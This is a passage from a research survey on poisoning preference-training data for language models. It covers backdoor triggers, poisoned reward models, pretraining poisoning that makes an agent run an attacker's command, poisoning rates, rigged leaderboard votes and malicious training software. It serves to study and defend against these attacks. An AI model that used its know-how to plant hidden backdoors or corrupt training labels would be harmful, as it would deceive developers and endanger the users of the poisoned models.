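The language model was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters against the poisoned reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The backdoor generally emerged in both only when they poisoned 5% of the data, or about 2,100 conversations. Poisoning 3% was enough if they trained for two passes over the prompts instead of one, or if they poisoned only conversations about murder, though the murder backdoor carried over poorly to other harmful topics.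 They called RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attacks and thought that poisoning 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

The attacker has difficulty in the last phase of training, when the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, because a malicious rater can't write or label those answers. The poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer only after the language model produces one in response to a triggered prompt, and at low poisoning rates few prompts contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr also suspected that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to work with raters who often disagree.

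None of this contradicts the theorems. Prompts with the trigger had only false labels, and the reward model learned to match them. The protection came from the starting model's existing behaviour and the limited opportunities to change it during training, rather than from the labels. A theorem that assumes the trainer can choose whichever policy scores best under the labels leaves out this protection, so it is fair to criticise applying it to language models on that ground.

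Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the same prompts for reinforcement learning, both of which help the attacker. But their test also put the attacker at a disadvantage, because they used answers that Anthropic had already collected from other models and so couldn't design prompts around the weaknesses of the model under attack.

### What later experiments changed

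Part of the robustness depended on the training method. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that a backdoor requires poisoning 0.5% of the data for DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO-based methods.

The larger revision came in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, where Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked two phases of training at once. Their first phase included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. They poisoned up to a few per cent of these by adding a trigger phrase and replacing the refusal with compliance. Poisoning 2%, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90% before preference training began. Preference training on clean labels then brought the success rate close to zero, so a developer who tested only the finished model would have concluded that the attack had failed.

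Swapping 5% of the preference labels after a clean first phase also achieved almost nothing when the developer used PPO. When Sanderson and colleagues combined this attack with poisoning the first phase, the backdoor returned in the larger models they tried, though not in the smallest, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Clean preference training had only suppressed the behaviour, and the poisoned reward model brought it back. They call the misleading result of testing each attack alone the "single-attacker illusion".

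This also complicates the 2023 result. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned examples in the first phase's data too, so their main experiments attacked two phases. They reported that the attack works even if the first phase is clean. But Sanderson and colleagues used other models and a different first phase, and found that poisoning 5% of the preference labels was not enough. The 5% threshold therefore describes a particular pipeline, not a safety margin for RLHF in general.

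Some newer results support the view that worst-case models are too pessimistic. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers who knew nothing of each other and used different trigger phrases, the PPO-trained model showed no measurable response to one phrase and almost none to the other. The attackers in that test had smaller budgets, at 1% of the refusals and 3% of the preference labels, but the result suggests that coordination is a real obstacle unless a single attacker supplies data to both training phases. A round of clean DPO between the two poisoned phases also largely stopped the first backdoor from resurfacing.

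### A preference learned but seldom expressed

An October 2026 experiment found a similar gap between what a model learns from labels and what it does, this time with DPO. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, mostly study how attackers can hide poisoned examples in data that improves benchmark scores. In one additional test, they poisoned 10% of the preference pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the preferred answer in each poisoned pair expressed an unrequested negative view of AI.

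| Model | Prefers the poisoned answer on training pairs, before and after | Expresses the negative view on new prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Attack success rates ranged from 82% to 100% in their main experiments, where the models learned directly from poisoned example answers, but those experiments used other tasks and models.

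Wu and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the DPO loss, which depends only on how much more probable the chosen answer becomes relative to the rejected one. Suppose a model would write the chosen answer with probability $10^{-60}$ and the rejected one with probability $10^{-58}$. If training cuts the rejected answer's probability to $10^{-63}$ and leaves the chosen answer's unchanged, the chosen answer becomes a thousand times more probable than the rejected one, but the model writes it no more often than before.

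The comparison overstates the gap. It uses pairs the model had trained on to measure the preference, but prompts the model had never seen to measure the behaviour, so some of the difference may be an ordinary failure to generalise. It also relies on a single run of each configuration. And 30% is still a poor result for safety, since almost a third of the smaller model's answers about AI carried an opinion planted by an attacker. Other attacks on DPO have had much higher success rates with far fewer corrupted pairs, including one by Sanderson and colleagues that reached 100% with 2% of the pairs flipped.

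### How much a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows that one attacker's method didn't work on one model, but the same method may work on another. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of Anthropic's data so that models trained with DPO would mention a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" Across 22 models, the average rise in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others, so a developer can't infer a new model's robustness from its size.

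The wording of the trigger mattered just as much. The attack raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by only 5.6 points with the original phrase, but by 96.6 points with "SUDO" as the trigger. Someone who had tested only the original phrase might have called the model robust. An attacker who can test triggers on a public model will learn which wording works before attacking the real target.

Experiments like these can show that a defence is unsafe, but they can't establish a limit on what attackers can do. The theorems do establish such limits, but under assumptions that language models satisfy only loosely. Failed attacks are still useful for setting priorities. Rando and Tramèr's result gives developers a reason to watch the reinforcement-learning phase and the data that comes before it, though not a reason to stop checking labels.

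### Raters who want something for themselves

Another objection is that the theorems misdescribe the attacker's motives. Many people who distort feedback want something from the system, and a trainer can change which behavior it rewards. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies sellers on a recommendation platform who misdescribe their products to be recommended more often. The paper sets no corruption budget. If the platform trusts the descriptions, every seller exaggerates until all the products look equally good, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$.

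The remedy is to expel sellers who exaggerate. In the simplest version, the platform knows how much each feature is worth, so it can compare the total reward a seller promised in its descriptions with the total users got. After $n$ recommendations, the platform permanently drops the seller if the promised total exceeds the actual total by more than $2\sqrt{n\log T}$. In a million rounds, a seller with 10,000 recommendations can overpromise by about 0.07 per recommendation before it is dropped. The threat keeps exaggeration small, and regret grows only with $\sqrt{T}$ when each seller acts in its own best interest. Regret grows at the same rate in a version for platforms that don't know how much the features are worth.

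The method works because the platform eventually observes the true reward. Someone training a model on preferences usually sees only more labels, so they would need some labels they already trust to catch a dishonest rater.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bring the idea closer to preference training. Each of $k$ raters has a reward function of their own, and the trainer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters. One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers:

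| | Rater 1's reward | Rater 2's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, the trainer picks A. But rater 1 can pretend to dislike the feature that rater 2 values. The two opinions on that feature then cancel out in the trainer's sums, so the trainer picks B and rater 1 gains 0.25 at rater 2's expense. With more raters, a single strategic rater can provably make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that none of the raters cares about.

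A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by lying. In the worst case, any strategyproof method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, however many labels it has. With ten raters, that could mean losing 90% of the achievable reward. The proof uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one particular voter or always chooses between the same two candidates.

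A trainer can avoid the impossibility result by accepting that raters will have a small incentive to lie and assuming that the policy can adjust each feature independently. The trainer then fits a separate reward model to each rater's labels and takes the median weight on each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five raters give bluntness weights of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the trainer averages them, the last rater can raise the result from 4 to 6 by reporting 16. If the trainer takes the median, the result stays at 4 for any number above 4 that the last rater reports.

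Assuming that raters are selfish rather than malicious doesn't by itself make the problem milder, because one selfish rater can do as much harm as a saboteur if the trainer ignores incentives. But a selfish rater will tell the truth when it benefits them, so the trainer can use incentives to encourage honesty. A saboteur wants the model to fail, so honesty never serves their purpose, and losing a dollar per label won't deter someone whom a third party pays to mislabel answers.

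The median limits a saboteur somewhat, because one false report can move it only as far as a neighbouring honest one. It stops working when attackers control more than half of the rater accounts. It also needs a great many labels from each rater. With $k$ raters, $n$ labels per rater and $d$ features, Kleine Buening and colleagues guarantee a suboptimality gap of order $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring coverage and logarithmic factors. For 100 raters and ten features, reducing the second term to 0.1 would take about ten million labels from every rater. The method may do much better in practice than its guarantee, but they report no experiments that would show it.

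## The view that worst-case models are too optimistic

Many of the guarantees described so far keep the loss small when malicious labels are a small share of the data. Critics object that such guarantees reassure developers too much. A model with a small average loss can still give a few disastrous answers, and in experiments a few hundred poisoned examples have been enough to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, argue that researchers should analyse such attacks by the number of poisoned examples they need rather than by percentage. If they are right, a developer who dilutes an attack with ten times as much honest data gains very little protection.

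### What an average hides

Regret and the suboptimality gap both average over prompts. Suppose a backdoor trigger appears in one prompt in a million, and the trained model always responds to it with a harmful answer that loses the full unit of reward. If the model is otherwise perfect, its suboptimality gap is 0.000001. With ten features and a million comparisons, the bound $d\sqrt{T}$ allows an average loss of 0.01 even when every rater is honest, which is ten thousand times the loss from the backdoor.

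If the average loss is at most $G$, the loss on a share $q$ of the prompts can be as high as $G/q$. To keep the loss on the triggered prompts below one half in this example, $G$ would have to be below 0.0000005. With ten features and an error floor of order $d\varepsilon$, fewer than one label in 20 million could be malicious, ignoring constants.

If one prompt in a million draws a harmful answer, a popular service that answers a billion prompts a month would give 1,000 harmful answers a month. An attacker who knows the trigger can also type it as often as they like, so its frequency in ordinary use may be irrelevant.

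The scale of the rewards causes a similar problem. The theorems assume every reward is between 0 and 1, so no answer can lose more than one unit, however much harm it does. If a dangerous answer is 10,000 times as bad as a clumsy one, a clumsy answer can lose at most 0.0001. A guarantee that the average loss is at most 0.01 is then worthless, because a model that answered every prompt clumsily would lose only a hundredth of that.

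Tests on ordinary prompts miss backdoors for the same reason. In most of Fu and colleagues' experiments, poisoning changed behaviour on prompts without the trigger by less than 2%. Wu and colleagues' poisoned models still improved on a general dialogue benchmark during preference training, as they would have with honest data.

Small attacks may be even harder to detect than their size suggests. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that if the training loss depends smoothly on the poisoned share $\varepsilon$, the damage to quality on clean text is generally proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Cutting the poisoned share from 1% to 0.1% would reduce that visible damage a hundredfold. In their training runs, however, the damage followed a power law with a fractional exponent that changed with model size and training time, so the factor of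 a hundred is only a rough guide. They also measured general damage and planted no backdoors.

### Backdoors from a few hundred preference labels

The earlier comparison, in which a backdoor took 0.5% of the data for DPO and at least 4% for PPO, needs some qualification. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used the 42,537 preference pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data, of which 0.5% is about 212. It trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters each. Each poisoned pair had a trigger in the prompt and swapped labels. One version of the attack poisoned randomly chosen pairs, and another poisoned pairs likely to have a large influence on training.

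GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. The table gives its ratings for Llama 2 after five passes over the data.

| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Influential pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When attackers chose influential pairs, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs worked about as well as poisoning 4% at random. With random pairs, attacking DPO took about as much poison as attacking PPO. So most of the eightfold difference comes from selection, although DPO seems to make selection easier. Rando and Tramèr had tried choosing pairs with a large difference in reward, but it did not help against PPO.

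The attack also took time to work. After two passes over the data, the 0.5% attack scored 2.09 with influential pairs and 1.99 with random ones. On a second measure, which used a clean reward model as the judge, the 0.5% attack with influential pairs was still somewhat weaker than the random 4% attack after five passes.

To find the influential pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a copy of the target model on clean data. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential pairs, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train therefore gains less from selecting pairs this way.

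Without a trigger, the attack required corrupting far more of the data. Flipping 25% of the labels, chosen for influence, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Similarly, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues (2025), which found that an attacker who adds false preferences to a dataset may need a large number of them to mislead the trainer. These figures are somewhat reassuring for a developer who worries only about a general decline in quality, but they don't apply to backdoors.

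PoisonBench covers more models. Besides the attack that made models mention a chosen name, Fu and colleagues tried to make answers worse whenever a trigger appeared. They poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points in all 22 models, as scored by a separate reward model. Honesty fell by at most 12 points.

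Larger models were no more resistant to this second attack. In all six model families tested at more than one size, the largest model had a greater average drop over the four qualities than the smallest. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the drop rose from 16 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33 at 32 billion. Larger models may have dropped more simply because they started with higher quality. The first attack showed no consistent trend with size.

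Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% in the first attack. The logarithm of how often a model mentioned the chosen name rose roughly linearly with the poisoned share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but their fitted curves don't support this very well. For Llama-3-8B with Tesla as the chosen name, the curve gives mentions in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.07% with 0.1% poison and 4.5% with 3%. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, so most of the increase comes at the higher shares.

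### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share comes from text, not preference labels. Souly and colleagues studied both pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and later fine-tuning on example answers. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

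The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a trigger appeared. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a curve to the results in which the number needed grows roughly as $\log\log n$ for a dataset of size $n$, which means it barely grows.

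Further training weakened these backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained the German-speaking models further on German questions with English answers. Fewer than 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly removed it from a smaller open model whose pretraining they had poisoned. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a developer can do only if they suspect what that behaviour is.

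Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a pretraining backdoor that lasted much better. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models to carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that a trigger would make the model run an attacker's command. They used only clean data in every later stage, first training on example answers, then using DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and finally using reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

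In the largest model (4 billion parameters), the attack success rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end of training. Honest preference labels made almost no difference. The final rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. The poisoned models never ran the command on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, and their general test scores after pretraining were within a point of clean models' scores.

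Three details make the 92.7% success rate less alarming. Hu and colleagues made 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the command, so the rate could be 92.7% even if only 8% of single attempts succeeded. The rate also depended heavily on the trigger. It was high for ordinary text that might appear in a user's own request, but a rare string of symbols reached only 10.5% in the largest model. Finally, the attack was large by Souly and colleagues' standards, since 0.1% of the training text is about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 420,000 in their 250 documents.

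*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that size had the opposite effect. Its attack had no trigger and shifted which of two rivals a model favoured. After training on example answers, about 40% of that shift remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The two studies used such different attacks and models that neither establishes how vulnerable a much larger model would be.

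The 250 figure is not universal either. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with varying numbers of clean and poisoned examples. As Souly and colleagues also found, whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. But fewer than 750 never worked, even though 750 made up 49% of the smallest dataset, and success became common only from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, though, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

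The share of poisoned examples can still matter for attacks without a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) shifted a model's general attitude towards a chosen subject and found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number.

### Damage beyond the poisoned examples

Neural reward models don't keep topics separate, so false labels on finance can harm answers about medicine. The lower bounds that grow with $d$ exclude this harm because they assume that labels on one topic reveal nothing about another.

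Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took two strong public reward models with 8 billion parameters each and trained them further on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance. The labels always favoured plausible but harmful advice over sound advice. They tested the models on new pairs from eight fields, and on eight open-ended questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. For comparison, they trained models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one.

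The table shows how often the Llama-based reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Test topic | Original model | After harmful medical labels | After harmful financial labels | After polite medical labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0% | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| Finance | 0% | 83% | 100% | 3% |
| Law | 0% | 97% | 100% | 13% |
| Relationships | 0% | 55% | 90% | 2% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 17% | 37% | 0.1% |

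Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on harmful data in one narrow area makes a model worse in areas the data didn't cover. Developers could easily miss it. On RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, the model's score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after training on the financial labels and to 78.5 after training on the medical ones. Both corrupted models still beat the other reward model, which was uncorrupted and scored 77.9, so a developer choosing among those three by score would have picked a corrupted one.

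Language models were more resistant. Puri and Prakash used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model underlying the Llama-based reward model, on the same 1,000 pairs. The share of test pairs in which it assigned the harmful answer a higher probability rose from 25% to between 67% and 71%. Yet none of the 800 answers it wrote to the open-ended questions was misaligned. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the model learned a preference that did not appear in its own answers. A corrupted reward model could still do harm by steering another model's training, though Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that this effect might be weaker than the reward scores imply.

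The experiment doesn't show how few malicious labels an attacker would need. All 1,000 training pairs had the harmful label. They equal only 0.004% of the 26 million curated pairs that the original reward models had learned from, but they came last, with no honest pairs mixed in. If malicious raters worked alongside honest ones, the honest labels would counteract the malicious ones throughout training, and their effects might spread between topics just as well. The experiment does undermine the assumption that the damage stays on the topic under attack. A developer who checks labels only on dangerous topics could miss an attack made through labels on a harmless topic.

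Backdoors can also spread to new triggers. Fu and colleagues added a year to every prompt in a preference dataset, using 2022 and 2023 for the clean pairs and 2024 and 2025 for the poisoned pairs, which made up 3% of the data. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 on prompts with the clean years and 27 on prompts with the poisoned years. On prompts dated 2026 and 2027, which were not in the data, it was 28 and 32. The model had learned something like "from 2024 on", so it responded to triggers that a search of the training data would not have found.

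Damage can also build up across training stages, whereas the theorems on preference labels cover a single dataset and take the rest of the process as given. Sanderson and colleagues measured this for DPO on a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
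| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

They describe the second and third attacks as having the same total budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. The combined attack used fewer examples, about 450 compared with 640, and only about 23 of the 450 were refusal examples. A preference dataset with 1% of its labels corrupted can therefore be more dangerous than one with 1.5%, depending on what happened in an earlier stage. An audit of the preference labels alone would rank the two in the wrong order.

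Later training stages don't necessarily undo the damage either. Sanderson and colleagues found that, in a three-stage process, a backdoor planted during DPO persisted through PPO training with a poisoned reward model.

### What the lower bounds already allow

The lower bounds are compatible with all of these attacks. Suppose an attacker adds $m$ poisoned samples that carry a trigger to $N$ clean samples, and that a share $q$ of the clean samples also contain the trigger. Among the samples with the trigger, the malicious share is

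$$\frac{m}{m+qN}.$$

This local contamination is what matters for triggered prompts, for the same reason as when attackers concentrate on one topic. The table shows the local contamination for 250 poisoned samples. The fourth column applies the earlier two-worlds formula, with the triggered samples counted as votes on a single pair of answers.

| Clean samples | Malicious share of all samples | Local contamination if $q$ = 0.1% | True win rates left unsettled if $q$ = 0.1% | Local contamination if $q$ = 0 |
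|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 71% | 0% to 100% | 100% |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 20% | 37.5% to 62.5% | 100% |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 2.4% | 48.8% to 51.3% | 100% |

Collecting more data dilutes the attack if the trigger sometimes appears in honest data, but if it never does, the local contamination stays at 100% however large the dataset becomes. For an attack on all prompts, $q = 1$ and the formula reduces to the ordinary contamination fraction. This would explain why success depended on the number of poisoned examples for Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but tended to depend on the share of poisoned examples for attacks without a trigger.

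Some upper bounds also take this into account, including Zhang and colleagues' guarantee of order $\varepsilon/\xi$ for single-step tasks, where $\xi$ is their measure of coverage. If the trigger is the rarest feature, $\xi$ is the share of samples that contain it, and $\varepsilon/\xi$ equals $m/(m+qN)$. If honest data never contain the trigger, the guarantee is empty, as it should be.

The optimism comes from the list of features. A trainer who doesn't think of the trigger will leave it off the list, and the guarantee will look sound because a linear reward model can't respond to a feature it doesn't have. But a neural network reads the whole prompt and can learn to respond to any phrase in it, including the trigger.

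The formula describes what the data can't rule out, not what a network will learn. With $q = 0$, local contamination is 100% whether there is one poisoned sample or 250, but Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned samples. Clean data contain no evidence about an unused trigger either, yet models trained on clean data generally ignore it. Networks seem to treat an unfamiliar phrase as irrelevant until the training data contain enough evidence that it matters. The amount needed depends on the model, the planted behaviour and the training settings. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 16-fold increase in the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

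Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a partial theory of what a network will learn. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, and ask how strong a trigger must be when a fraction $\pi$ of one class is poisoned. The required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the neuron's features are fixed in advance, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if they can adapt to the data. An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned samples therefore needs a trigger about three times as strong when the features adapt, instead of ten times. To first order, the poison does not affect clean accuracy in either case. In experiments with image classifiers, attacks had the same advantage against networks that learn their own features.

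This suggests that theorems that assume fixed features overstate how hard it is to plant a backdoor in a neural network. But it doesn't fully explain the results on language models. For a trigger of a given strength, the attack's success in Seddik and Seddik's model still depends on the share of samples that are poisoned, not the number. It is also unclear how to measure a phrase's strength as a trigger.

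The claim that the theory is too optimistic therefore mostly criticizes how people might use it. With ten features and 250 poisoned samples among ten million, the floor $d\varepsilon$ is about 0.00025. That is negligible as an average over all prompts, but the model could still give a harmful answer to every prompt that contains the trigger. A developer who wants a safety guarantee has to bound the loss on those prompts separately. Keeping the local contamination below 5% would take more than 4,750 honest samples that contain the trigger. A developer can buy that many labels on a known dangerous topic, but not on every phrase an attacker might choose.

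## How much feedback a real attacker can reach, and what the attacker knows

The dispute over whether the theorems are too pessimistic or too optimistic is partly about which labels an attacker can reach. Attackers who supply 0.5% of all labels can cancel out the honest evidence on one small topic, but only if they can concentrate their labels there. A user who types their own prompts can do this, but a hired rater usually can't, because the developer decides which pairs each rater sees. So an attacker's share of the labels often matters less than whether they can choose which ones they supply.

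The table compares the main routes into training. The shares are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Route | Share an attacker might control | Chooses the prompts? | Sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired rater | 0.1% to a few per cent | No | One pair at a time |
| Labelling contractor | Everything the firm supplies | Rarely, but decides who labels what | Every pair it handles |
| Public preference dataset | All of a dataset the attacker publishes | Yes | The whole dataset |
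| Users' ratings | Grows with the number of accounts | Yes | Their own conversations |
| Public comparison votes | Hundreds or thousands of votes | Yes | Two anonymous answers, and any past votes the site publishes |
| Training software | Everything | No, but can alter them | Everything |

### Hired raters and contractors

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to corrupt paid labels. An attacker can sign up on a crowdwork site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, get a job with an outsourcing firm, bribe existing raters, or infect a rater's computer with software that submits false comparisons. These methods let the attacker set labels but not change the prompts or answers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calls an annotator who can only change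 labels arguably the most realistic attacker.

One determined person can supply a meaningful share of the feedback. At three minutes per comparison, a rater can label 1,000 comparisons in 50 hours. In a dataset of a million comparisons, that is 0.1%, roughly the share at which an algorithm tuned for clean data loses its protection. Supplying 1% would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Each rater's share is larger in a small workforce. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, so each did about 2.5% of the work on average.

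But if the developer assigns pairs at random, a rater with 1% of all labels gets about 1% of the labels on every topic. This makes the attacker much weaker than the lower bounds assume. With a million records spread evenly over 100 kinds, the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' proof could use a 1% budget to corrupt all 10,000 records of one kind. A randomly assigned rater would handle only about 100 of those 10,000, and could make a true win rate look like a tie only if that rate was between about 49.5% and 50.5%.

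Specialist work is more vulnerable to a malicious rater. If five doctors label all the medical pairs, each supplies a fifth of the evidence on medicine, even if medicine is a small part of the whole dataset. One malicious doctor could make any true win rate between 37.5% and 62.5% look like a tie.

A dishonest manager at a labelling contractor is even more dangerous because they may be able to see all the pairs the firm handles, send some to accomplices, or edit labels before delivery. Such a manager closely resembles the attacker in the theorems who inspects the data and replaces chosen records.

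There is good evidence of careless and dishonest labelling, but the motive is usually money. In June 2025 the magazine *Inc.* reported that Scale AI, a large labelling contractor, had struggled to contain "spammy behavior" from unqualified contributors while working on Google's Gemini models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers in their study had used a language model for a summarising task meant for humans. These people wanted to be paid for less work and had no evident interest in corrupting a model. But if unqualified people can get work on a leading developer's project, a saboteur probably can too.

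### Users, public votes and public datasets

Users can direct their feedback at any topic because they write the prompts. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, describe an attack by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which ordinary users put trigger words into their prompts to influence the preference data a company collects from them. Such users never see the rest of the data and, like the attacker in Huber's model, can only add to it. This may be enough on a rare topic. If honest users have rated 500 answers about a particular drug, ten fake accounts with 50 ratings each can match that number.

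The best-known case of users spoiling a chatbot is Microsoft's Tay, which began posting on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft took it offline within a day, after it had posted racist and sexist messages, and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Tay is weak evidence about preference training because it didn't learn from preference labels, and users obtained some of the worst messages by telling it to repeat their words. But it does show that strangers will coordinate against a public chatbot without being paid.

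OpenAI's experience in 2025 is more relevant, although it involved no attack. In April it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after release because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI had released the update because its usual tests looked good. It explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can evidently influence training enough to change a model's behaviour. But this bias came from a great many honest users who liked agreeable answers, and an attacker would need a very large number of accounts to shift general behaviour as much.

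Visitors to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena also write their own prompts, then vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulates an attacker who wants to promote one model. With 200 models and even sampling, that model appears in only 1% of comparisons, which limits an attacker who votes only when it appears. Votes on other comparisons also affect its rank because the site fits all the scores together, and strategies that used every comparison worked better. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of new votes were enough to raise a model's rank.

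Five hundred votes would be 0.03% of that total. The result is a poor guide to how easily the same votes could corrupt a reward model, because neighbouring models on a leaderboard may be almost tied, so a tiny change in score can swap their ranks. A reward model trained on all the votes would barely change, unless the attacker had aimed the votes at a topic with little other evidence.

Public preference datasets give an attacker the most access of any of these routes. Someone who publishes a dataset writes the prompts, answers and labels, and can include a trigger in as many prompts as they like. Many of the backdoor experiments assumed this kind of access. The attacker's share of the training data then depends on how much of the dataset a developer uses. If a developer adds 10,000 of the attacker's pairs to a million others, the attacker controls about 1% of the data. An established dataset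 from a reputable publisher is much harder to alter, but anyone can download it and use it to plan an attack on similar data.

### The software that runs the training

Many developers train models with software that other people wrote. Entezami and Naseh point out that TRL, an open-source library for preference training, had more than 8 million downloads by January 2025. They consider what could happen if an attacker altered such a library or built a malicious one.

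In Entezami and Naseh's test, a user wants to train a model to produce less hate speech. The platform uses a classifier to find the pairs in the user's preference data that involve hate speech, then flips their labels. The test used 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, and the classifier had selected a quarter of them.

| Share of the selected pairs flipped | Accuracy, DistilBERT reward model | Accuracy, GPT-2 reward model |
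|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Accuracy fell by only three to seven points even when every selected label was reversed. These figures are for Anthropic's general test set, so they probably understate the damage on hate speech. The user might also attribute such a small drop to ordinary variation between datasets. Entezami and Naseh then used the corrupted reward models to train three GPT-2 language models. A clean reward model generally gave these models' answers lower scores, although the pattern differed between the three.

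All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and no human judged the answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The attacker's access matters more than the size of the effect, because malicious training software could alter the reward model or the finished language model directly, without changing any labels. A guarantee that assumes a limited corruption budget doesn't protect against this attack, which is closer to the unlimited corruption in Everitt and colleagues' result.

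### What an attacker gains by choosing labels

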